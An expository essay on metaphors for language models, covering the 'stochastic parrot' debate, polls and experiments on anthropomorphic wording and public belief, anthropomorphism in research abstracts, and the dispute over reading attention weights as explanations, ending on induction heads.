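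Few people expected it. As recently as July, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the date in the 2040s, and a week beforehand they still put it at about 2035. Claude had put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05%. These forecasts don't show that anyone was relying on the parrot metaphor, since someone who believes that models reason well could still expect the most famous problem in mathematics to take longer.

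If matching patterns is enough to make a major contribution to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, calling a model a pattern matcher no longer gives us a reason to expect it to fail at a hard problem. A defender of the metaphor could still insist that Claude only matched patterns, but that wouldn't restore the reason.

### Meaning, grounding and accountability

None of this refutes Bender's claim that models lack communicative intent. Someone can solve an equation on a beach without wanting to tell anyone the answer, so a correct answer isn't evidence of that intent. Bender's remark that a model "has no idea what it's saying" is more open to challenge. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, which is roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the understanding that comes with a body and experience. The physics results are good evidence of functional understanding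 but have almost no bearing on the other kind.

They also leave open much of the problem of grounding, which is how words connect to the things they refer to. Mathematics suits a system with no contact with the world, because a proof is valid if its symbols follow the rules. Many of the physics problems also started from an established theory, and no agent had to build an instrument or take a measurement.

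Chandra and colleagues note that physicists reach a well-defined calculation only after they have a theory and a good question to ask of it. In their experience, agents lack "taste" in choosing problems and rarely switch to an easier, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

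Capability results affect the question of accountability least. When a chatbot gave an Air Canada customer false information, a tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer such errors, but someone would still have to be accountable for them.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) similarly objects that no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof document or to understand it. It also says that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The checks announced the next day largely answered the objection about certainty, but a program that accepts 17 million lines doesn't explain the ideas in them.

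*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), from a number theorist's blog, welcomes the result but tells students that the goal is understanding, not being first. Alpöge expects that mathematicians will soon simplify the proof greatly. If they do, the complaint about understanding will weaken, but the one about responsibility may not.

The original parrot paper's concerns about environmental impact and training data also remain. GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost about $116 for all 50 problems, but that figure doesn't show the environmental impact of training the model or whose writing it learned from. People can accept that a model is very capable and still want its developer to document both.

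### From oracles to parrots

The linguist Brigitte Nerlich has recorded how the popular metaphors changed. In 2024, Nerlich asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest metaphors for chatbots, then had Claude sort them, for *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors* (Making Science Public). Many were magical or flattering, such as "oracle", "crystal ball" and "language wizard". The parrot appeared among the metaphors for risk. Nerlich quotes a social media user who objected that the parrot metaphor overemphasizes statistics and neglects the models' "deep" hierarchical structure.

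In November 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Science* that AI metaphors affect how people use, study and regulate these systems. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (Making Science Public, 2025), Nerlich found that critical metaphors had become more common and more specific. They included "funhouse mirror", "snake oil" and "theft-tech", alongside the older "parrot" and "JPEG". Nerlich also noticed some cautious optimism, and saw people pointing out that some familiar criticisms, such as that models invent references, no longer applied to newer models.

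The shift is plausible, but the two lists came from different sources. Chatbots supplied much of the first list, and Nerlich joked that none of them would want to be called a "bullshit engine". The second list came mainly from academic papers, often by people who study harms. Measuring how public language changed would require collecting metaphors from the same kinds of sources in both years.

Some metaphors that play down a model's abilities still liken it to a living thing. Nerlich describes a scale of human-likeness that places "stochastic parrot" above "neural network" and "database". A real parrot wants food and company, even if it doesn't understand the words it repeats. "Autocomplete" and "JPEG" avoid suggesting that a model has desires, because people don't expect a keyboard or an image file to want anything.

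### Do people start to see themselves as language models?

A common reply to "it's just autocomplete" is that people are just autocomplete too. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Capraro proposes two ways this belief might spread. People may notice that models write like humans and infer that humans think like models. They may also start describing themselves with terms such as "training data" and "next-token prediction" because they now hear them everywhere. Nerlich mentions one possible sign of this, the comparison of children to language models that might get the wrong training data.

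The inference is unsound for the same reason as the argument that models trained to predict the next token can only learn surface patterns. Two systems can produce similar text by different means, just as one objective can lead to different computations. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. But these similarities are not a full account of human thought, which also involves bodies, emotions, relationships and responsibility.

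Capraro suggests that the belief could make workers seem easier to replace, or lead doctors to give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look. These are hypotheses, and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

It would be difficult to test whether language models have changed how people think about their own minds, because people compared the mind to machines long before ChatGPT. Some neuroscientists also hold that the brain constantly predicts sensory input, so a person who says "my brain is a prediction machine" may have got the idea from neuroscience. Researchers could instead ask people whether they agree with claims drawn specifically from descriptions of language models, such as that people choose each word without any idea of where the sentence is going. They could then check whether agreement rises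 after people use a chatbot or read an explanation of one.

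## Do the metaphors change what the public believes about AI?

Pollsters have already asked people what they think happens inside a chatbot. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighted to match the population. Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the data they released. One question was what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

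| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

The shares add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to pick something. Random guessing would have given each answer about 25%, so many of the 28% who chose the right answer may not have known it. Far more people chose the database answer than guessing would explain. Regular chatbot users were no better informed, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the next word, so using a chatbot evidently doesn't teach people how it works.

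The poll doesn't show where the database idea comes from. Some people may have met the lookup metaphor in an explanation, but others may be thinking of search engines, or of the many chatbots that do search the web. Mishra worries that people who imagine a database will trust the answers too much because they think somebody has verified them. That is plausible, but testing it would require checking whether people who imagine a database trust chatbots more than people who don't.

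A question about the word "hallucination" shows a metaphor's effect more clearly. About half of the respondents (51%) knew that it refers to AI making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. So about a fifth chose the literal meaning of a word that specialists no longer hear as a metaphor, though some of them were probably guessing. A person can know that chatbots make things up without knowing the jargon, so the answers don't quite support Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can invent things.

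### Twelve thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". Unlike a poll with fixed answers, this question could capture ideas the researchers hadn't thought of. They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of 12 months, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors.

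Software sorted the metaphors by meaning into about 50 groups, and the researchers merged these into 20, such as "tool", "brain", "god" and "thief". They used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. "AI is a friend" scores higher for human-likeness than "AI is a library".

Over the period, the average score for human-likeness rose by 34% and the score for warmth by 41%. These scores are computed from wording, so the first figure doesn't mean that 34% more people came to see AI as human. Chatbots also became more capable and more widely used during those months, so people may have been responding to the products rather than to descriptions of them.

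The metaphors predicted attitudes fairly well, even though each person gave only one sentence. Together, the scores and groups accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in how willing they were to adopt it. The most informative groups were "god", "brain" and "thief", and people who chose "thief" trusted AI less.

But a person who calls AI a thief has probably already decided not to trust it. Cheng and colleagues also told participants the question was about how they were thinking, not about accuracy, which invites people to express an attitude. The correlation would look the same if metaphors had no influence on trust.

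People who choose more human-like metaphors don't reliably trust AI more. Older people and people of colour tended to choose more human-like metaphors and to trust AI more. Women also chose more human-like metaphors than men, but they tend to trust AI less. It also matters whether a human-like metaphor brings to mind a friend or a thief.

### Machine, tool or companion

To find out whether descriptions cause beliefs, researchers have to assign the descriptions at random. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. For the first experiment, in November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none with much knowledge of AI, to watch one of three short videos or no video.

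Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had similar introductions and conclusions and explained that models learn from huge amounts of text. The rest of each video presented language models as machines, tools or companions. These portrayals were based on Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physical mechanism, by purpose and by intentions. The machine video explained next-word prediction, the tool video gave tips for writing prompts, and the companion video described models as social partners.

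Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"):

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
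| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video therefore increased mind attribution, which is how much people credit something with mental capacities. The overall difference of 0.36 is 6% of the scale's range. Even after the companion video, people rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale.

The machine video, which explained how a model predicts words, didn't reduce mind attribution. Its viewers gave models about the same ratings as people who had seen no video, who averaged 2.44. Viewers may have had little reason to give lower ratings, because most already thought that models have almost no emotional capacities, and a mechanical explanation doesn't imply that a computer can't remember things or do computations.

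Some of the companion effect probably comes from people repeating what they had heard. Viewers were asked to use what they had just learned. The companion video's narrator compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings". That video also showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed a box labelled "LLM". Chen and colleagues checked for repetition by leaving out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned. The effect remained, so viewers did draw some conclusions of their own.

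Viewers of the companion video attributed more of a mind to language models than viewers of the tool video did, but they did not trust the models more. When asked whether they trusted the models' results, they averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for viewers of the tool video.

The videos also made people more confident in their answers. Viewers rated their confidence at 4.95, compared with 4.47 for people who had watched nothing, although the two groups rated the models' capacities about equally on average. Similarly, the climate articles with an extended metaphor increased readers' sense of understanding without improving their scores.

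### Contradictions and reliance

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two options, and read a response from an invented language model called Theta before each answer. Half of the responses were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. One response included the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later the claim that diving there is completely banned.

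The companion video again increased mind attribution, but none of the videos had a clear effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was between 74% and 77% in all four groups.

The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its contradictory ones. Viewers of the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

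Viewers of the machine video became more sensitive to contradictions, which is encouraging. But that doesn't mean they became better at spotting errors, because contradictory responses in the experiment were right as often as consistent ones. Outside the experiment, a response that contradicts itself is probably less reliable than one that doesn't, so noticing contradictions could still be useful. It wouldn't protect anyone from a falsehood that is fluent and consistent.

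Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. Its viewers rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 on average if they were asked before working with Theta, and at 5.41 if they were asked afterwards. A few minutes with an unreliable assistant evidently made people think less of models in general. Most real chatbots contradict themselves much less often than Theta did, so ordinary use might not have this effect.

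Across all groups, ratings of AI's cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's metaphors for AI became more human-like up to August 2024. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different periods and a person can call AI a friend without rating its memory highly.

### How the machine video explained attention

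The machine video includes a metaphor for attention, one of a transformer's internal operations. The narrator explains that attention helps a model "pay attention" to clues in the text, and asks viewers to complete the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The narrator suggests that viewers may have noticed that "favorite" is positive, that "to" often comes before a place, and that "summer" narrows down the options. The narrator then says attention in language models "works similarly", with many operations that each focus on a different clue.

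The comparison correctly conveys that a transformer runs many attention operations, which let earlier words affect the prediction. But viewers don't learn that each operation computes a weighted average, and they may conclude that each one looks for a clue a person could name. Someone who knew only this explanation would be surprised that many of these operations put most of their weight on a marker at the start of the text.

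Chen and colleagues asked viewers of this video what the mechanism for understanding context is called. The options were "Attention", "Contextual Evaluation", "Excitement" and "Understanding". A viewer who remembered the name could answer correctly without knowing how attention works.

The machine video therefore compared a model with a person but did not change mind attribution. This is only weak evidence against the worry that any human comparison makes people see a mind, because the same video also described models as computer programs that predict words from statistics. The attention comparison may have raised mind attribution while the rest of the video lowered it by a similar amount.

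### The same facts in different words

The companion video differed from the others in its claims as well as its wording. Critics of anthropomorphic language, which describes a system in terms of human traits or mental states, usually fear that wording such as "the model decides" misleads people even when the facts around it are accurate. Testing this requires two texts that report the same facts in different words.

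In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote pitches of fewer than 80 words for 16 invented products, such as drones, tutoring apps and legal advisers. Each pitch had an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. 954 people compared pairs of products, one described anthropomorphically and the other plainly. They said which product they would trust more, which would give its users better output, or both in turn.

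The wording made almost no difference. Of 4,985 choices about personal trust, 51.0% were for the product with the anthropomorphic description. A sample that large would probably have revealed a preference of more than two or three percentage points above an even split. One of the researchers, Bender, co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper and has long criticized anthropomorphic language, so a wish to defend such language is unlikely to explain the result.

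People did prefer anthropomorphic wording for some products. In the first round, Inie and colleagues described recommendation systems and personal assistants with verbs of thinking, such as "know" and "decide", and people chose these descriptions 56.5% of the time when asked about personal trust. In the second round, the researchers used verbs of thinking for tutoring and shopping apps, and the share fell to 49.8%. They switched to verbs of action, such as "monitor" and "choose", for the recommendation systems and assistants, and people still chose the anthropomorphic descriptions 55% of the time. The preference seems to depend more on the product than on the kind of verb, though nobody knows why.

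One category of wording used biological terms such as "neural nets", "neurons" and "synapses", which are the closest thing in the experiment to a metaphor for a model's internals. Across both rounds, people picked the product described this way in 48% of 1,243 choices about personal trust, so these terms don't seem to make a product more trusted. People might still infer from them that the product learns or feels as a brain does, but Inie and colleagues did not ask about that.

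Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong. One was more willing to let AI transport goods than to let it transport people, and others chose whichever product would do less damage if it failed. When the stakes differ this much, a verb may have little effect on the choice.

### Eight pages about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read and asked about opinions instead of products. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems into an anthropomorphic and a plain version of each set, each seven to eight pages long. For example, the anthropomorphic version read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain one had "the mechanisms behind them".

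A fifth set of articles warned of disasters that AI could cause. Its purpose was to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. After excluding people who scored below 7 out of 9 on questions about the texts, Hou and colleagues had 815 participants. They asked for opinions before and after the reading, on five-step scales for the two topics below:

| Articles | Change in view of AI's effect on society | Worry about losing control, after reading |
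|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | +0.13 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | +0.10 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | 2.49 |
| Warnings about AI | −0.40 | 3.07 |

Both versions of the articles about language models made people slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by the same amount. The warnings made people clearly more negative and reduced their confidence in safety testing.

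An article's subject affected beliefs about losing control of AI more than its wording did. All five groups started at about 3.2. The statements they rated after reading were more extreme, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, so a drop was to be expected. But people who had read about language models ended up about 0.4 higher than people who had read about recommendation systems. Changing the wording made a difference of less than 0.1 for either subject.

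Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 6 in favour of no effect means the results are six times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of roughly the size the researchers consider meaningful. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes by a factor of more than 3, which Hou and colleagues count as moderate evidence. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

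The evidence is weaker for language models alone, with seven of the 13 outcomes favouring no effect and six inconclusive. These results depend heavily on how large an effect Hou and colleagues were looking for. They treated an eighth of the scale, or 12.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, as a small but meaningful effect. The experiments on crime metaphors suggest that a single word changes opinions by 5 to 7 points at most. When Hou and colleagues halved their expected effect to about 6 points, only two of the 13 outcomes still favoured no effect by a factor of 3.

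Their experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects of wording, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one for crime. Hou and colleagues also point out that even a small effect could matter if millions of people read such language or if the effect builds up over time.

Hou and colleagues tested whether people who read anthropomorphic language start to write that way themselves, which is one way the effect might build up. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading the articles. For language models, the study found strong evidence that the articles' wording made no difference to how anthropomorphic the descriptions were. It also reports strong evidence that people used more anthropomorphic language after reading the warnings, but the Bayes factor given is 2.67, which is below even the study's threshold for moderate evidence.

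### Why the video had an effect and the rewording did not

These experiments may seem to disagree, but they tested different things:

| | Videos | Product pitches | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Claims, examples, pictures and wording | Wording | Wording |
| Length | Under 5 minutes | Under 80 words | 7 to 8 pages |
| Main outcome | Mental capacities of models | Choice between products | Opinions about AI and society |
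| Result | Companion video raised ratings | No overall preference | Little or no effect |

The most important difference is probably that a viewer who hears that a model "truly cares" is given a new claim to believe, which may be false, while a reader who sees "the model answers" instead of "the model outputs an answer" learns nothing new. The warnings about AI fit this explanation because they changed opinions by making claims about danger. The difference between articles about language models and articles about recommendation systems fits it too.

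Longer exposure can't explain the result, because the articles took much longer to read than the videos took to watch and had no substantial effect. A higher concentration of human comparisons might still matter, since the companion video made models sound like people throughout. The experiments all measured effects within a single session, so they don't show how reading such language for years affects people.

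The findings also depend on what each study measured. Neither Inie and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues asked whether AI has intentions or remembers things, so their readers could have come to see AI as more human without the results showing it. When Chen and colleagues measured something closer to trust or behaviour, the companion video didn't increase it. Together, the experiments suggest that what people say about a model's mind is easier to change than how they use its answers.

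People's existing beliefs probably limit all of these effects. About 86% of participants in the first video experiment had used ChatGPT, and 89% in the article experiment had used a chatbot, so most knew from experience roughly what these systems can do. Anthropomorphic wording may have had more influence in early 2023, when few people had that experience, or may have more influence today when it describes a new kind of system. It could also affect children or isolated people more than the adults who take online surveys.

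One could object that all the participants had heard of "artificial intelligence" long before the experiment, and that this name already compares a machine with a mind. If years of such language have shaped what people believe, eight pages of plain text won't change it. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both an effect and no effect would count as support. Researchers who hold this view should say where they expect a difference, for example between countries whose newspapers describe AI differently.

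### Does anthropomorphic wording shift blame from companies?

Another objection to anthropomorphic language is that it can shift blame from people to AI. If a newspaper reports that "the AI rejected the application", readers may see the AI as an agent and blame it, forgetting the company that built or used it. Inie and colleagues list this among the main risks that critics have raised.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the wording has this effect. Before and after the reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from most to least responsible in a set of cases. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, with life-threatening results.

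On average, people ranked the user most responsible and the AI system least responsible before they read the articles. The wording of the articles made no clear difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of 6 to 7 for the user, the developer and the AI system alike. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's rank by a factor of almost 5, but was inconclusive for the user and the AI system.

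The articles about recommendation systems provided a particularly direct test. The anthropomorphic version stated that these systems strongly influence what people buy, leaving out the companies that critics worry about, while the plain version stated that companies use the systems to do this. Readers of the anthropomorphic version ranked developers as slightly less responsible than readers of the plain version did, but the difference was only a few hundredths of a rank and could easily be due to chance.

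This counts against the idea that anthropomorphic explanations make people generally more forgiving of companies. But critics are often concerned with how the harm itself is reported, which Hou and colleagues didn't vary. Both groups read the same description, in which the restaurant's chatbot "gives incorrect information". A proper test of the critics' claim would need to compare two reports of the same accident, one in which the chatbot misinforms a customer and one in which the restaurant does so through its chatbot.

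Ranking also doesn't measure how much more people blame one party than another. Someone who holds the company entirely responsible and someone who thinks it is barely more responsible than the others could give the same ranking. Asking people how much compensation the company should pay would reveal such differences. Legal liability doesn't depend on what newspaper readers infer, and Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's mistake.

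### How common is such language in the news?

Even a small effect could matter if most of what people read about AI is anthropomorphic. Hou and colleagues cite several studies of large collections of text showing that anthropomorphic language recurs in news coverage, research papers and public descriptions of AI. Inie and colleagues add that it appears to be increasing in the news.

How much anthropomorphic language researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Hou and colleagues count a phrase as anthropomorphic if it uses a verb strongly associated with people or presents the AI as acting independently. By this standard, "the model answers the question" counts, but "the model predicts the next token" doesn't. Researchers would find far fewer cases if the definition also required a reference to feelings or beliefs. Most readers probably read "answers" without imagining a person,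 so a high total could consist largely of harmless phrases.

News articles can also combine different metaphors. Chen and colleagues collected real examples of each message before making their videos, and two of these came from the same *New York Times* article about Claude. One was the sentence "A.I. language models are prediction machines." The other, an example of the companion message, described fans who praise Claude's sensitivity and consult it about their relationships. Someone who reads the whole article gets both messages, whereas each participant in the experiment got only one.

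### Testing a single metaphor

None of these experiments isolated a metaphor for one part of a transformer. The machine video compared attention with a viewer noticing clues, but people saw either the whole video or none of it. One of the articles that Hou and colleagues used explained self-attention, and its anthropomorphic version described the technique as enabling models to "understand" how parts of a text relate to each other, but that passage was only a small part of what readers saw. Inie and colleagues varied biological terms but asked people only which product they would choose.

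The machine video would be easy to adapt for such an experiment. One group would watch the original, and another would watch a version in which the narrator explains attention as a weighted average, using the same sentence about summer activities. The rest of the video, including the drawings and the description of next-word prediction, would stay the same.

Researchers could then ask both groups what happens to the other words' weights when one word's weight rises, and what an attention head returns when nothing in the text is a good match. They could also compare the groups' ratings of mental capacities. The 40 capacities that Chen and colleagues used already include "paying attention", whose rating should change most if people take the metaphor literally. If the ratings for intentions and feelings also rose, that would support the fear that a metaphor for one operation affects how people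 picture the whole system.

Judging by the margins of error that Chen and colleagues report, the companion video changed mind attribution by about 0.4 standard deviations, and one passage should have a smaller effect than a whole video. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the video's, the experiment would need about 330 viewers for each version, almost three times as many as watched each video in 2024.

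## Do the metaphors change what researchers believe and study?

Unlike the people in those experiments, researchers choose many of the words themselves and work with them every day. One researcher warned half a century ago that this could lead them to fool themselves.

### UNDERSTAND or G0034

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a part of a program will do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's warning that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a summary of the paper, notes that McDermott admitted to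 making the mistakes it ridicules.

Mitchell makes the same criticism of the names of tests. When a model beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, one headline was that it had outperformed humans at understanding language. The test covered only a narrow part of that ability, and models could often do well on such tests by using statistical shortcuts. Mitchell also suspects that human terms unconsciously influence experts, and quotes a lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo describing when it "thought it would win". The quotation shows that experts talk this way, but not that it harms their reasoning.

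Shalizi applies McDermott's criticism to "attention", "query" and "key". But a term can also pass McDermott's test. If GPT-6 Astra had been called G0034, it would still have solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, and people could still argue from those results that it understands some physics.

### Counting human terms in research papers

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers describe their systems in human terms. They used AnthroScore, a measure that hides the name of the system in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronoun would fit the gap:

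> score = log((probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it")

If "he" and "she" together get 3% and "it" gets 2%, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.4. Anything above zero counts as anthropomorphic. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract if at least one of its sentences about a system, network or model scored above zero:

| Abstracts | Period | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
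| 41,836 in language processing | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |
| 158,847 in computer science | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those about large language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | Over 40% | 48% |

The percentages in the last two rows are doubtful. They come from the paper's text, but the axis on its chart of the same trends runs only from about 12% to 30%. The text and the chart's caption both report a rise, so the direction is more trustworthy than the percentages.

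The rise could also have causes other than a change in how researchers think. An abstract counts if even one sentence qualifies, so longer abstracts are more likely to count. If each sentence had a 3% chance of qualifying, 14% of abstracts with five such sentences would count, and 22% of those with eight. Ibrahim and Cheng also found that the high-scoring verbs include many that researchers routinely use for language models. Part of the increase across computer science may therefore come from more papers being about language models.

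Within language processing, human terms were most common in papers on ethics, dialogue and interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. They were least common in work on topics such as syntax.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with assumptions than with vocabulary. They tie human comparisons to five of them:

| Stage | Assumption | Work it has inspired | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
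| Training | Methods that suit people also suit models | Word-like tokens, written reasoning | Reading raw bytes, reasoning in activations |
| Alignment | A safe model should reason about human values | Training on human preferences | Detailed rules for each role |
| Evaluation | Tests for people also measure models | Exams, multiple-choice questions | Tests based on how models are trained |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like motives | Research on "sycophancy" and "deception" | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
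| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat windows | Structured forms and suggested inputs |

They want more work on the alternatives to human comparisons, but they don't want researchers to give up those comparisons, which they credit with inspiring advances such as chain-of-thought prompting.

The link between comparison and assumption is convincing for evaluation. Exams were designed to separate stronger students from weaker ones, and they miss some of the ways models fail. For example, Ibrahim and Cheng cite work by McCoy and colleagues showing that models do worse when a task or the wording of its answer is rare in their training text, even if the task is no harder for a person.

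The link is much weaker for tokens. The usual way to choose them, byte-pair encoding, began as a data compression method. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of symbols, which shortens the text and saves computation. Engineers had good reason to adopt it whether or not they thought models should read the way people do.

The framework therefore identifies where a comparison may have narrowed research, but it doesn't establish whether the comparison or the method came first. Following particular names over time helps answer that question.

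### Attention weights as explanations

If attention in a network were like attention in a person, the words with the largest weights would be the ones that led to the answer. Researchers often assumed this, and many papers printed sentences with the heavily weighted words highlighted.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mainly used recurrent networks with one attention layer on top, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

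To measure each word's importance, they deleted the words one at a time and recorded how much the output changed. They also calculated how sensitive the output was to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, attention's average agreement with the sensitivity measure ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the dataset. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

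This contrast suggests that the reading goes wrong because the vector at "waste" also contains information from the words around it by the time a recurrent network applies attention. A large weight on that position therefore isn't necessarily a large weight on the word. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer.

Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found another set that emphasized "was" and left the prediction at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

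The head worked through earlier shows how this can happen. Its values were 10, 20 and 60, and weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave an output of 16.95. Weights of 0.305, 0.695 and 0 give the same output, although they put most of the weight on B and none on C.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but not those on alternative weights. When a network reduces a 179-word review to a single number, the weights can be rearranged in many ways without changing that number. Jain and Wallace had also adjusted the weights separately for each review, without finding a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the weights can offer one explanation without being the only one.

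They began by checking whether the networks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered the score by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets from the debate. They then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with weights as different as possible from the original ones. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that saw every word in isolation. If the alternative weights were just as good an explanation, they should have helped this network just as much:

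| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention layer | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. The original weights clearly beat the alternative on three of the four datasets, which is good evidence that they aren't arbitrary. On the anaemia records, the alternative did just as well, so that result gives no reason to prefer the original weights. Many readers of a highlighted sentence also assume that the highlighted words caused the prediction, which is a stronger claim than that the weights are useful to another network.

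The dispute partly changed what researchers do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two methods that have since become standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, then multiplies the results across layers. It ignores the values, so it would still assign importance to an attention sink that contributes almost nothing. Relevance propagation works backward from the output through the feed-forward layers as well as attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a further move towards changing attention heads and measuring the effects.

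The old reading is also still in use. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports that people typically take attention scores as a measure of importance, and it treats the scores as at least one explanation of a model despite the controversy. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory has not settled that controversy.

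The name "attention" probably made it easier to mistake the weights for measures of importance, but researchers had other reasons to read them that way. Attention weights are positive, sum to one and are simple to plot, so they look like percentages of importance. If Bahdanau and colleagues had called them "mixing weights", somebody would probably still have highlighted the largest ones. About five years after the name appeared, researchers were testing this reading in experiments, which mostly did not confirm it.

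### How a communication channel helped to find induction heads

Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream as a communication channel is a metaphor that seems to have helped. According to their contribution notes, evidence of neurons that clear space in the stream informed this description. If the stream is a channel, it is natural to ask which parts of the network use it to pass information to which others.

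The algebra lets researchers answer this. Suppose a text contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again, and each name is one token. The explanation of how a two-layer model predicts "Byron" has four steps:

1. A head in the first layer gives most of its weight to the previous token. At "Byron", it adds information about "Ada" to the stream.
2. The stream is a sum, so the vector at "Byron" is now the original vector for "Byron" plus what the head moved from "Ada".
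3. A head in the second layer multiplies this vector by its key matrix. Multiplying a sum gives a sum of products, so the key has two separate parts:

> key at "Byron" = K × ("Byron") + K × M × ("Ada")

4. M is what the first head does to the information it moves, and K is the second head's key matrix. If the product K × M makes the key match a query from "Ada", the second "Ada" puts its weight on "Byron", and the head raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

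The product K × M connects two heads that the architecture diagram doesn't connect directly. If the product is large, the second head draws heavily on what the first one added. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They calculated the size of these products for every pair of heads, for queries, keys and values, and compared them with what random matrices would give. The connection that stood out was between a previous-token head in the first layer and the keys of several heads in the second, which were the induction heads.

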